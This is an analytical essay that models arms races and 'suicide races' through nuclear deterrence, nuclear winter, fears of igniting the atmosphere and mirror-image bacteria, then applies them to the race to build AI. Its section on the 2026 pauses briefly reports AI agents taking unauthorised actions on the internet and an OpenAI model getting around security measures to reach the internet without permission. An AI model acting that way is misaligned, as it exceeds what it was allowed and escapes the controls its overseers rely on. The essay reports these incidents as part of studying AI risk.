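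If a setback to either player wiped out both players' earnings, self-interest alone would not make them more careful. An unsafe player with a safe rival would have the same expected points as before, so the lower threshold would stay at 51.5 per cent. If two unsafe players shared a single risk, the upper threshold would rise from 92.1 to 100 per cent, because playing safe would no longer protect a player's earnings from the rival's setback. If each brought an independent risk, the upper threshold would stay at 92.1 per cent.

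The thresholds fall if the players can lose more than their earnings from the race. Suppose any setback also took away 100 points that each player had brought into the game, and that two unsafe players created independent risks. Starting would then be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 28 per cent, and following a rival only if it were below about 37 per cent. Above that, a self-interested player would stay safe whatever the rival did.

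## Weapons and technologies that threatened their own makers

The players in these experiments could lose only money. In a few real cases, people have had to consider whether something they could do would ruin everyone, including themselves. Governments faced this question over nuclear war, physicists over the first atomic bomb, and biologists recently over a kind of bacterium that nobody has yet made.

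### Striking first

According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study that the US Congress ordered, the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to amass enough nuclear weapons to deter the other from striking first. The payoffs given earlier for such a standoff look like this as a table, with striking in the place of building:

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
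|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **Strike** | −2, −5 | −4, −4 |

This is a stag hunt in which a first strike destroys only some of the rival's weapons. If *q* is the chance that the rival will strike, holding back is worth −5*q* and striking is worth −2 − 2*q*, so a side should strike only if it is more than two-thirds sure that an attack is coming. Holding back is risk-dominant, unlike in the stag hunt based on Jervis's ranking, where a one-in-nine chance that the rival would arm was enough to make a state arm. But a convincing false alarm could still make a frightened government sure enough to strike.

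In this model, a lone attacker's loss of 2 units comes entirely from retaliation by the rival's surviving weapons. Suppose that an unanswered attack would gain the attacker 1 unit by removing a dangerous enemy. If the chance of retaliation is *r*, attacking a rival that would otherwise hold back yields 1 − 3*r* on average, which is a gain whenever *r* is below a third. A suicide race has no such threshold, because a builder dies whatever anyone else does afterwards.

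The attacker's risk therefore depends on the other side's decisions and equipment. A country that has already been hit gains little by hitting back, which is the weakness of any suicidal threat, but an attacker has to be more than two-thirds sure that it won't. Governments have also made retaliation more certain by hiding missiles in submarines. If a first strike could not weaken the rival's blow, the −4s in the table would become −5s. A side would then gain nothing by striking, even if it were certain of being attacked. If firing itself lowered its payoff even slightly, striking would be strictly dominated, as building is in a suicide race.

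Engineers can also make missiles accurate enough to destroy a rival's weapons before launch. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate*, writes that many strategists in the American nuclear weapons complex still favour a posture based on a potential first strike. Players who fear retaliation can try to escape it in this way, but doing so may frighten the other side into striking early.

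Neither superpower fired nuclear weapons at the other, which fits the table if each expected the other to hold back. This is weak evidence for the model, since a government might have held back for moral reasons or because it saw nothing to gain from war. Fear of retaliation also did not stop either from building weapons. At their peak, the world's nuclear arsenals were more than six times as large as they are now.

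### An attack that needs no reply

In 1983, five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a paper in Science arguing that a nuclear war could darken and freeze the Earth. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter* (2024) describes how scientists and policymakers fiercely debated the idea for the rest of the decade. In the proposed mechanism, burning cities produce large amounts of black soot. If the soot rises above the weather, rain can't wash it out, and the sun heats it, which lifts it higher. It then blocks sunlight for years, and crops fail.

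Sagan concluded that if the United States destroyed the Soviet Union's cities, the smoke could threaten American survival even with almost no retaliation. Robock and Toon (2012) wrote in *Self-assured destruction* that an attack by either side could be suicidal. Their title is a play on mutual assured destruction, in which the victim's retaliation destroys the attacker.

They argued that even a small war could do great damage far away. In their example, India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of the size dropped on Hiroshima, using about 0.03 per cent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. Temperatures fall below those of the Little Ice Age, and harvests in parts of the United States and China drop by about 20 per cent for four years and 10 per cent for a decade. Later estimates, which Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so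 far*, brought together, cover larger wars:

| Soot in the upper atmosphere | War that might produce it | Estimated effect on food |
|---|---|---|
| **5 million tonnes** | India and Pakistan, 100 small bombs | World output of four staple crops falls about 12% in a single year |
| **37 million tonnes** | India and Pakistan, more and larger bombs | 1 to 2 billion people starve |
| **150 million tonnes** | The United States, Russia and their allies | More than 5 billion people starve |

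In the largest war, more than 90 per cent of people in the United States, Russia and China would starve. Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could still feed themselves. These estimates assume that international food trade stops and that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Robock and colleagues left out the collapse of social order, which would make matters worse.

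The 90 per cent figure comes from a scenario that includes attacks on American, Russian, Chinese, European and Japanese cities, so it reflects smoke from both sides' attacks. It doesn't estimate what the smoke from one side's attack would do to the attacker. If each side's attacks produced half the smoke, a one-sided attack would produce 75 million tonnes, twice the amount that, according to the table, would starve a billion people or more. That would be a disaster for the attacker as well, but the published figures don't show what share of its population would die.

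### How much soot would rise

The main dispute is whether large amounts of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Ross reports that studies conflict on this but largely agree that the world would cool substantially if it happened. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cool the planet much.

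Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found that severe cooling is likely, while those at the weapons laboratories have mostly found that it isn't. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called Sagan a "propagandizer". He argued that nobody could know whether the Earth would cool, but did not directly deny that it might. Ross thinks that the laboratories' interest in new weapons has shaped their judgment, but adds that Sagan's side was not politically neutral either and that criticism of its findings can still be sound. Robock's group campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons.

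The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not try to settle the dispute. It recommended that future studies use four scenarios, ranging from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands. The committee found the greatest uncertainties in how cities would burn and how people would respond, and explained that uncertainty accumulates with every step from the explosion to the harvest. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

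A potential attacker can decide whether to strike without knowing for certain if the smoke from its attack would ruin it. Suppose it could destroy all of its rival's weapons and so escape retaliation. It would then be like a lone builder in Grace's safety-or-suicide race, with *p* as the chance that its own smoke ruins it. If victory is worth 10 units, the attack uses up 1, and ruin means a loss of 100, attacking is worthwhile only if *p* is below about 8 per cent. The uncertainty that Teller stressed would not justify a first strike, because the attacker would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the smoke was harmless.

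The comparison with a suicide race is still imperfect, because the harm grows with the amount of soot. An attacker who believed every figure in the table could limit the soot by using fewer weapons or aiming at missile silos in open country. Retaliation would also put more smoke over the fields of the victim's own survivors, which gives the victim a further reason not to hit back. Nuclear winter thus weakens ordinary deterrence, but it also adds a deterrent that doesn't depend on the victim's decision to retaliate.

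Robock and colleagues believe that fear of nuclear winter helped to end the arms race. When asked in 1985 about the effects of nuclear war, Ronald Reagan mentioned the year without a summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the 1800s, and said of nuclear winter, "It's possible." Mikhail Gorbachev recalled in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. These statements are evidence that both leaders took the danger seriously, but they don't show how much it influenced them, since both also had financial and political reasons to cut their arsenals, and Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards. Robock and colleagues admit that they don't know how to measure the effect of their more recent work.

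Military planning seems to have changed much less. According to Ross, the Pentagon's assessments have covered only the immediate effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. A loss that planners leave out of their calculations can't deter them, however large. The findings had a clearer effect on countries that have no nuclear weapons but would go hungry after a war between others. In 2017, 122 of them voted for a treaty banning the weapons, which none of the nine nuclear states has joined.

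### Setting fire to the air

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb worried that it might kill everyone, even without enemy retaliation. In the summer of 1942, Teller suggested that the bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller took his calculations to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe, whose account appears in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, was sceptical from the start. Teller then gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work settled the question, in Bethe's view.

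Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946, a year after the first test, though Konopinski and Teller had produced an earlier report in 1943. They compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air turn energy into radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. A reaction can sustain itself only if the gains exceed the losses. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made a catastrophe more likely. For example, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that nearly every sufficiently energetic collision would cause a reaction.

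The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter, until the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Reaching that temperature would take a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and in such a large mass of hot air another process would drain energy from the electrons even faster. The abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces in part, concludes that no self-propagating chain of reactions is likely to start. The last page is more cautious, mentioning a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and calling for further work because the experimental foundations were unsatisfactory.

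In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, ruled out the danger of runaway fusion under any conditions found on Earth. They calculated that even if the oceans contained 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take an explosion of 20 million megatons.

### What Compton would have risked

Before the calculations were finished, Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the theoretical work, took a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the bomb project. The trip probably took place in July 1942, since the discussions that prompted it were held at Berkeley that month, before the Los Alamos laboratory existed. Nautilus dates it to July 1943 and has Oppenheimer leaving from Los Alamos.

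Compton reportedly said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. He reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

Compton's remark about the Nazis is better sourced than the limit of three in a million. He gave the remark in his own memoir, published in 1956, so it at least shows what he wanted people to think he had felt. He was writing 14 years later, when he knew that the air had not caught fire and that Germany had lost. The limit comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959. In her account, the work went on because the calculated chance turned out to be slightly below three in a million. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability. Their ratio of 1.6 might correspond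 to almost any probability, depending on how far one trusts the physics. When another physicist revived Buck's story in 1975, Bethe rejected it.

Taken at face value, the limit means that someone who refuses to build at a risk above three in a million must think doom is about 333,000 times as bad as the prize is good. This figure comes from the formula for the starting threshold and ignores the cost of the project.

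Any calculation would also struggle to meet this limit. If one careful argument in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and one such mistake in ten would be fatal, the remaining risk is ten in a million, whatever the argument concludes. Designers at Los Alamos made a serious mistake in 1954, when they expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons. It produced 15 because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react.

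Compton's comparison also leaves out that if atomic bombs could ignite the air, a German bomb would do so too. An American decision to stop would have saved the world only if Germany failed to finish its own bomb or learned of the danger in time. So if the calculations had confirmed the danger, the Americans would have had a strong reason to share them with Germany. German officials had apparently heard of a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote after the war that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. Speer's memoirs are often self-serving, and Germany had more practical reasons to give up on a bomb, chiefly that it could not expect to have one in time for the war.

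While *p* was unknown, the Americans may have been in a suicide race. Once they had convinced themselves that *p* was close to zero, they were in an ordinary arms race and went ahead. But the flash at the first test, in July 1945, lasted so long that James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. The following year the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

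### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make mirror-image versions of these molecules, and some biologists hoped eventually to assemble them into a living cell.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that nobody should create bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror-image bacterium. Viruses that kill bacteria and many of the organisms that eat them might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through soil and water and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists were biologists who had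 been working towards mirror-image cells themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up the goal after looking into the risk. The group recommended that research aimed at creating such bacteria stop unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for it.

Mirror-image bacteria are the closest of the four cases to a suicide race. The organism itself would harm its makers, wherever it first escaped, without any rival having to retaliate. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of this, because nobody has made such a bacterium. The warning rests on what biologists know about immunity and ecology. One objection is that the bacterium might starve, because most food would have the wrong handedness for it. The scientists considered this and thought it could probably live on nutrients that have no handedness.

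A laboratory would also gain little by building a mirror-image cell first. Mirror-image molecules may make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living cell. A laboratory beaten by a rival would lose some scientific credit and not much else. Suppose, in the terms used earlier, that the gain from building alone and the loss from coming second were each worth 2 units, with a building cost of 1 and a loss of 1,000 from doom. A laboratory would then start only if it put the risk below one in a thousand. If the loss from coming second were no greater than the cost of building, it would have no reason to follow a rival at any level of risk.

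The warning also came early. Its signatories thought that a mirror-image bacterium was at least a decade away and would need large investments, so they could stop before anyone had built a company or a weapons programme on it. Meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed the harder question of where to draw the line. For example, a mirror-image version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins would be valuable for making drugs, but also a large step towards a mirror-image cell. If researchers disagree about which step is too dangerous, they again face a series of steps in which nobody can identify the fatal one.

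### The case that is missing

The biologists held back easily because most of those able to do the work agreed that it was dangerous and had little to gain from it. They needed neither a treaty nor proof that a rival had stopped. The physicists faced a determined enemy and had a great deal to gain, but their willingness to stop was never tested because their calculations ruled out the danger. Governments with nuclear weapons also had much to gain, and the risk was disputed. They refrained from using the weapons but continued to build them.

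Grace lists technologies that people have slowed down for safety or ethical reasons, including some that were valuable. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Early researchers in genetic engineering organised a moratorium on some of their own experiments. Many countries have avoided human cloning and genetically modifying babies without an explicit agreement, though Grace thinks these techniques would make a country more competitive. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.

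Her examples count against the idea that people always pursue a technology once it becomes profitable. But a country that delays a vaccine doesn't expect a rival to use the vaccine to conquer it, and the benefits of modifying babies would take decades to arrive. A government that expected a technology to give it a decisive military advantage within a few years would be much more tempted to pursue it. Physicists in the 1940s did hold back publications, but they did so to keep German scientists from learning too much while the Allies built the bomb.

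A few good outcomes are also weak evidence of how large the risks were. Suppose humanity faced four separate choices, each with a 15 per cent chance of ending in ruin. It would survive all four about 52 per cent of the time, and the survivors might conclude that people handle such choices well. The four historical cases here are also not a random sample. They are famous because someone noticed the danger and wrote about it, so a technology whose makers never noticed the danger would not be on the list.

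Of the four cases, only the bomb project combined an unresolved chance of immediate ruin with a large prize and a rival close behind, and it did so only for a short time, between Teller's suggestion in 1942 and the calculations that answered it. Compton later said what he would have done if the calculations had come out differently, but he never had to do it.

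## What follows for someone who expects near-certain doom

Some people believe about AI what Compton only feared about the bomb, that finishing it would kill everyone. Grace drew a conclusion for them from her suicide race. If powerful misaligned AI means near-certain death, she argued, the existence of other possible builders is no reason to race. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. Building brings doom with near certainty, whoever does it.
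2. Doom is far worse for the builder than losing to a rival.
3. The builder gains nothing beforehand that outweighs the cost of building.
4. Building does not make a rival's AI less deadly.

A person who accepts all four premises has nothing to gain by building, whatever anyone else does. The second premise matters only if there is some chance of survival.

### The sliver of hope

Grace's friends defended racing by arguing that death wasn't quite certain. They said even a very small chance of survival justified it, because the whole future depended on who won.

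If the prize is worth 1,000 times the cost of building, following a rival is worthwhile until the probability of doom reaches 99.9 per cent, so even a 95 per cent expectation of doom does not make the game a suicide race. If doom is as bad as the prize is good, the game at 95 per cent is a stag hunt.

Even then, a player with these payoffs should build only if it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the rival will build. If doom is ten times as bad as the prize is good, the player has to be 99.5 per cent sure. The small chance of avoiding doom therefore justifies building only for a player who is about as sure that the rival will build as it is of doom.

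Grace gave two answers. The first, which she tested in her spreadsheet, was that safety work would help the rival too. The second was that foreign values might not be much worse than local ones, since any humans with access to a vast intelligence would have a similar chance of a good future. Her friends replied that the other side might be more foolish, and might use its power to lock in a poorly thought-out version of what it wants today.

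In the spreadsheet, an unaligned AGI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, but her first answer is also strong when doom is nearly certain. Let the best possible future be worth 1 and doom 0. Suppose that either side's victory leaves a 5 per cent chance of survival, and that a future with survivors is worth 0.3 if the player wins and 0.2 if the rival wins. If the player stays out, the rival wins and the expected value is 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.01. If the player races at even odds, the expected value is 0.05 × 0.25, or 0.0125.

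Racing is better by a quarter, as the friends said. But staying out would be just as good if the player did safety work that raised the rival's chance of avoiding doom from 5 to 6.25 per cent. And if racing made both sides hurry, so that the chance of survival fell from 5 to 4 per cent, its advantage would be gone. For someone this pessimistic, one percentage point is a fifth of the total chance of survival. The friends are right about a player who can't improve safety and whose racing doesn't reduce it.

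Grace adds that winning is futile for the more safety-minded side if it has no way to make its AI safe enough to survive. A side that is nowhere near solving alignment gains little by becoming responsible for solving it, especially if racing leaves less time to do so.

### Losing to China

Following a rival into building AI is worthwhile only if losing to it would be bad enough, and Western advocates of racing usually have China in mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he repeated in November 2026 that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop the technology first.

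A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* puts numbers on this position, giving Amodei's estimate of doom as 5 to 25 per cent and guessing that he sees a 50 to 75 per cent chance of permanent authoritarianism if nobody acts to prevent it. If building risks only doom and holding back risks only authoritarianism, then at 25 per cent for doom and 50 per cent for authoritarianism, building is better for anyone who thinks permanent authoritarianism is more than half as bad as extinction. A reasonable person could accept that argument. With doom at 95 per cent instead, holding back is better even for someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad.

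The case for restraint is weaker if China would build an equally deadly AI, because holding back then means a 95 per cent chance of doom and a 5 per cent chance of defeat. Someone who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction, and extinction a thousand times as bad as the cost of building, would also build at any probability of doom below 99.9 per cent. If defeat is only a hundredth as bad as extinction, the limit drops to 90 per cent, and someone who puts doom at 95 per cent should not build.

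How bad defeat would be depends partly on what the winner could do. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of racing to say what the winner would do next. The first country to build AGI would be at most a year or two ahead, and its rivals, now knowing that AGI was possible, would hurry to copy or steal it. The winner could try to cripple their projects by hacking or bombing them, or could appease them by sharing the technology. Otherwise it would have a year of rapid growth before they caught up, so it is unclear what advocates who reject such drastic steps would gain by winning.

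Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, divides the case for racing into four claims: it is possible to build an AI that would let one superpower dominate the world; it would be good for the United States to have it first; the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment; and trying to build it is still the best option for the United States once other countries react. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and take the others for granted.

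Mateusz doubts that such dominance is achievable. The United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get its way in any of them. On North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, at most a few hundred people with stone-age tools have repelled every attempt at contact, though Mateusz grants that outsiders have little to gain there. An AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to give its owner control of the world by morally acceptable means. Katzke and Futerman argued that a prize large enough to race for would bring a high risk of doom, but the risk could be high even if the prize were small.

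China's intentions are uncertain too. In its annual report, an official American commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the report cited no evidence that China was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found that the Chinese leadership was mostly interested in particular applications of AI, and warned that the American programme could start a race with China.

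*China won't win the AI race* reconstructs an argument that racing is justified if nobody can coordinate, and calls it sloppy. The essay's main complaint is that the argument's advocates show too little regret, since anyone who believes it should be trying hard to arrange a way out. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, so the burden of safety rules is too small to decide the race. That should reassure people who think careful development would be safe, but not those who expect even a careful winner's AI to kill them.

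### People who pass still die

In the suicide race, if every player passes, each gets a payoff of zero, as if they kept what they had forever, but real people grow old and die. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

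His simplest model assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *p* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives an average of 1,400 × (1 − *p*) years, which is more than 40 when *p* is below 97 per cent. This is the threshold for starting a race when the prize is 1,360 extra years, doom takes away 40 years and there is no cost of building.

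Someone who puts the chance of doom at 99 per cent can accept everything in the model and still refuse to build, because launching would give that person 14 years on average, while never launching would give 40.

The threshold rises with age. A person with 60 years left gains by launching at any risk below 95.7 per cent, and a person with ten years left at any risk below 99.3 per cent. An elderly head of government therefore has more selfish reason to gamble than most of the people who would share the risk. The threshold is lower for people who care less about the distant future. By Bostrom's method, someone who cares 3 per cent less about each year than about the year before should accept a risk of at most about 44 per cent. If superintelligence lengthened the average remaining life only from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent even without this discounting.

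Someone who expects near-certain doom could also favour building later rather than never. Bostrom models a delay in which safety research lowers the risk while people go on dying of other causes. He finds that the best delay is less than ten years for most starting points, but longer if the risk starts very high and research is slow. For a person who puts doom at 99 per cent and expects research to cut the risk by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 16 years, when the risk would be down to 19 per cent. About a third of the people now alive would have died by then, but life expectancy would average about 780 years, compared with 40 if nobody ever built. If the risk starts at 99 per cent and research does not reduce it, never building is the best choice in the model.

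Bostrom counts only people who already exist, but he notes that when future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds a similar gap between private and public interests. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than humanity should, so making AI somewhat safer could tempt them to launch it while it was still too dangerous for everyone else. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, is 58 and has fewer years left than the average person, which could give him a selfish reason to hurry. In *Full speed ahead*, he nevertheless calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

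Mortality gives people a reason to want superintelligence soon, but not a reason to be first, since a rival's safe AI could cure ageing too.

### Income before the end

Builders can make a lot of money before anyone finds out whether what they built is fatal. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, the largest such sale in history according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Grace wrote in Time that it may not matter much to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune. Such private gains can make it rational to follow others in building even when doom is certain, as the earlier example of the salaried builder showed.

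For a single employee, the private gain can easily outweigh the personal risk, because one resignation changes so little. Suppose an engineer's departure would lower the chance of doom by one in 100,000, and the engineer would pay $100 to avoid a risk of death that size. A purely selfish engineer would then stay for a salary just over $100 above what other jobs offer. But eight billion other people run the same risk. An engineer who valued each of those lives at a millionth of their own would count the risk as costing another $800,000. Income can explain why someone who expects doom keeps building only if they care almost nothing about strangers or believe their work makes almost no difference.

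Many people believe that if they don't build, someone else will. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's worry that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Even then, everyone would gain a year, including the player who held back. Grace points out that delaying AI by one year gives humanity eight billion extra person-years to find a solution, and that politics and public opinion can change quickly. If 40 years of life are worth ten units, one year is worth a quarter of a unit, so a player whose project would bring doom forward by a year has to gain more than that from building for it to be worthwhile.

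### The laboratory that thinks it is safer

In a passage that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic calls its strategy a calculated bet. The company believes that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. This is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium, the benefit of replacing a more dangerous AI with a less dangerous one.

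Even someone who expects near-certain doom can have reason to build first. Suppose that a player puts the risk from its own AI at 99 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 99.9 per cent. The player's AI then offers a 1 per cent chance of survival, ten times the 0.1 per cent chance with the rival's. If the player cares only about survival and building first would stop the rival, it should build first when it is sure enough that the rival would otherwise do so.

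However, a player who puts the risk of doom at 99 per cent if it builds and 99.9 per cent if its rival does must be very sure that the rival will build. Holding back is safer unless the chance of the rival building is above 0.99/0.999, or 99.1 per cent. If that chance is 98 per cent, holding back leaves a 97.9 per cent chance of doom, compared with 99 per cent from building. A player who put the two risks at 10 and 20 per cent would only need to think the rival more likely than not to build. Building therefore makes much more sense for a moderately worried player than for one who expects near-certain doom.

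Builders may also be wrong about how careful they are. In Time, Grace compares AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks sprinting might break the ice, but reasons that Bob might sprint anyway and that he can do it more carefully than Bob. Grace has also questioned how much the builder's character matters. If superhuman AI tends to end up with unacceptable goals of its own, the feelings of the person who switches it on make little difference, though she would still give a lot to be in the room when it happens.

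Anthropic is betting partly on building powerful AI first, but it also hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary, quotes Amodei's account of how this works in recruitment. He says that when new employees tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon become more interested in the practice. If this account is right, a company that builds AI can make its rivals' AI less deadly.

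The commentary objects that Anthropic's progress also encourages others to race to superintelligence, and that Amodei admits a company could set the same example from second place. For someone who expects near-certain doom, the example is worth setting only if the practices it spreads could plausibly prevent doom, because inadequate precautions would not prevent it even if every rival adopted them.

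### Racing and having a reason to race

Grace's argument is about incentives. It doesn't show that doom is likely, since that depends on how AI works, and it isn't a prediction that people who expect doom will refrain from building.

She later illustrated the gap between behaviour and incentives with what she called a Trojan horse race. Several cities are each racing to drag a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. A citizen who asks why the city is hurrying hears that the other cities are hurrying too. But unless those cities have looked inside, their haste is not evidence of what the horses contain.

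The story is less bleak than a suicide race, because a city that leaves its horse outside the walls is safe from the soldiers in its neighbour's horse. A player who passes in a suicide race still dies if the neighbour builds. The story therefore shows why other people's haste is a poor reason to hurry, but not why someone who has worked out what is in the horses would also want to stop the neighbours.

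### What builders seem to believe

People who build AI at full speed may think doom is unlikely, may not regard it as a loss, or may have misjudged their own incentives. Some may expect doom and dread it, but build anyway because they are nearly certain that others will.

In most cases, the most likely explanation for why someone races is that they think doom is unlikely. Suppose that one in ten of the people able to run an AI company expects near-certain doom. If 5 per cent of these pessimists would race anyway, and 80 per cent of everyone else would, then fewer than 1 per cent of racers are pessimists. We can infer from this what racers believe, but not whether they are right, because most of the people who thought AI was deadly chose not to race.

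Amodei's statements fit this explanation. In a January 2026 essay quoted in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on how developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, and he thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

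So Amodei denies that building brings near-certain doom whoever does it, and on his view Grace's conclusion does not apply to him. Yudkowsky and Soares also think the danger depends on the methods, but they reject his view that something like present methods could be safe if used with care. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* criticizes him for asserting this view more than he argues for it, and adds that he has to believe it because nothing else would justify his company's strategy.

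Different values may explain some of the rest. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an Axios report that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep control. Others hotly dispute this view, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. Employees who expect a safe handover think the AI will govern well, so they would not count a peaceful transfer of power as doom, though they would presumably still count being killed as doom.

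### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies slowed down, at least briefly, which a player in a one-round arms race never does voluntarily. In early September, Anthropic joined OpenAI in temporarily halting some training after AI agents in tests took unauthorised actions on the internet (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour span (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Later that month, an OpenAI model got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and that the company said this hurt its competitive position.

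On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz reports that he said no security incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News, Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and might extend the delay, but smaller research projects would continue. Also on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

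These pauses are what one would expect in a stag hunt, where each player's restraint makes it easier for the others to hold back. But a company could have more ordinary reasons to stop after its software broke into other people's computers. A short pause also doesn't imply a high estimate of doom. Suppose that a six-week delay lowers a company's chance of being first by two percentage points, that being first is worth 10 units, and that doom means a loss of 100. The company loses at most 0.2 units by waiting, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of doom by more than 0.2 percentage points. A company that put the chance of doom at 5 per cent could therefore pause out of self-interest.

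Anthropic's own policy shows more clearly which game the company thinks it is in. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, sets conditions for developing more dangerous systems. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a forum post that imagines the policy in action, quotes the rule for when Anthropic is in the lead. The company is to delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has used up its lead. Resuming once the lead is gone makes sense if following a rival is better than letting it go ahead alone. Someone who expected near-certain doom from either company's AI would see no reason to resume just because the rival had caught up.

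Häggström's criticism of Amodei shows how the same announcements look to someone with a much higher estimate. In September he compared Amodei's proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. The November essay promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that once AI is improving itself, a dangerous level of ability might be six generations of models away, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

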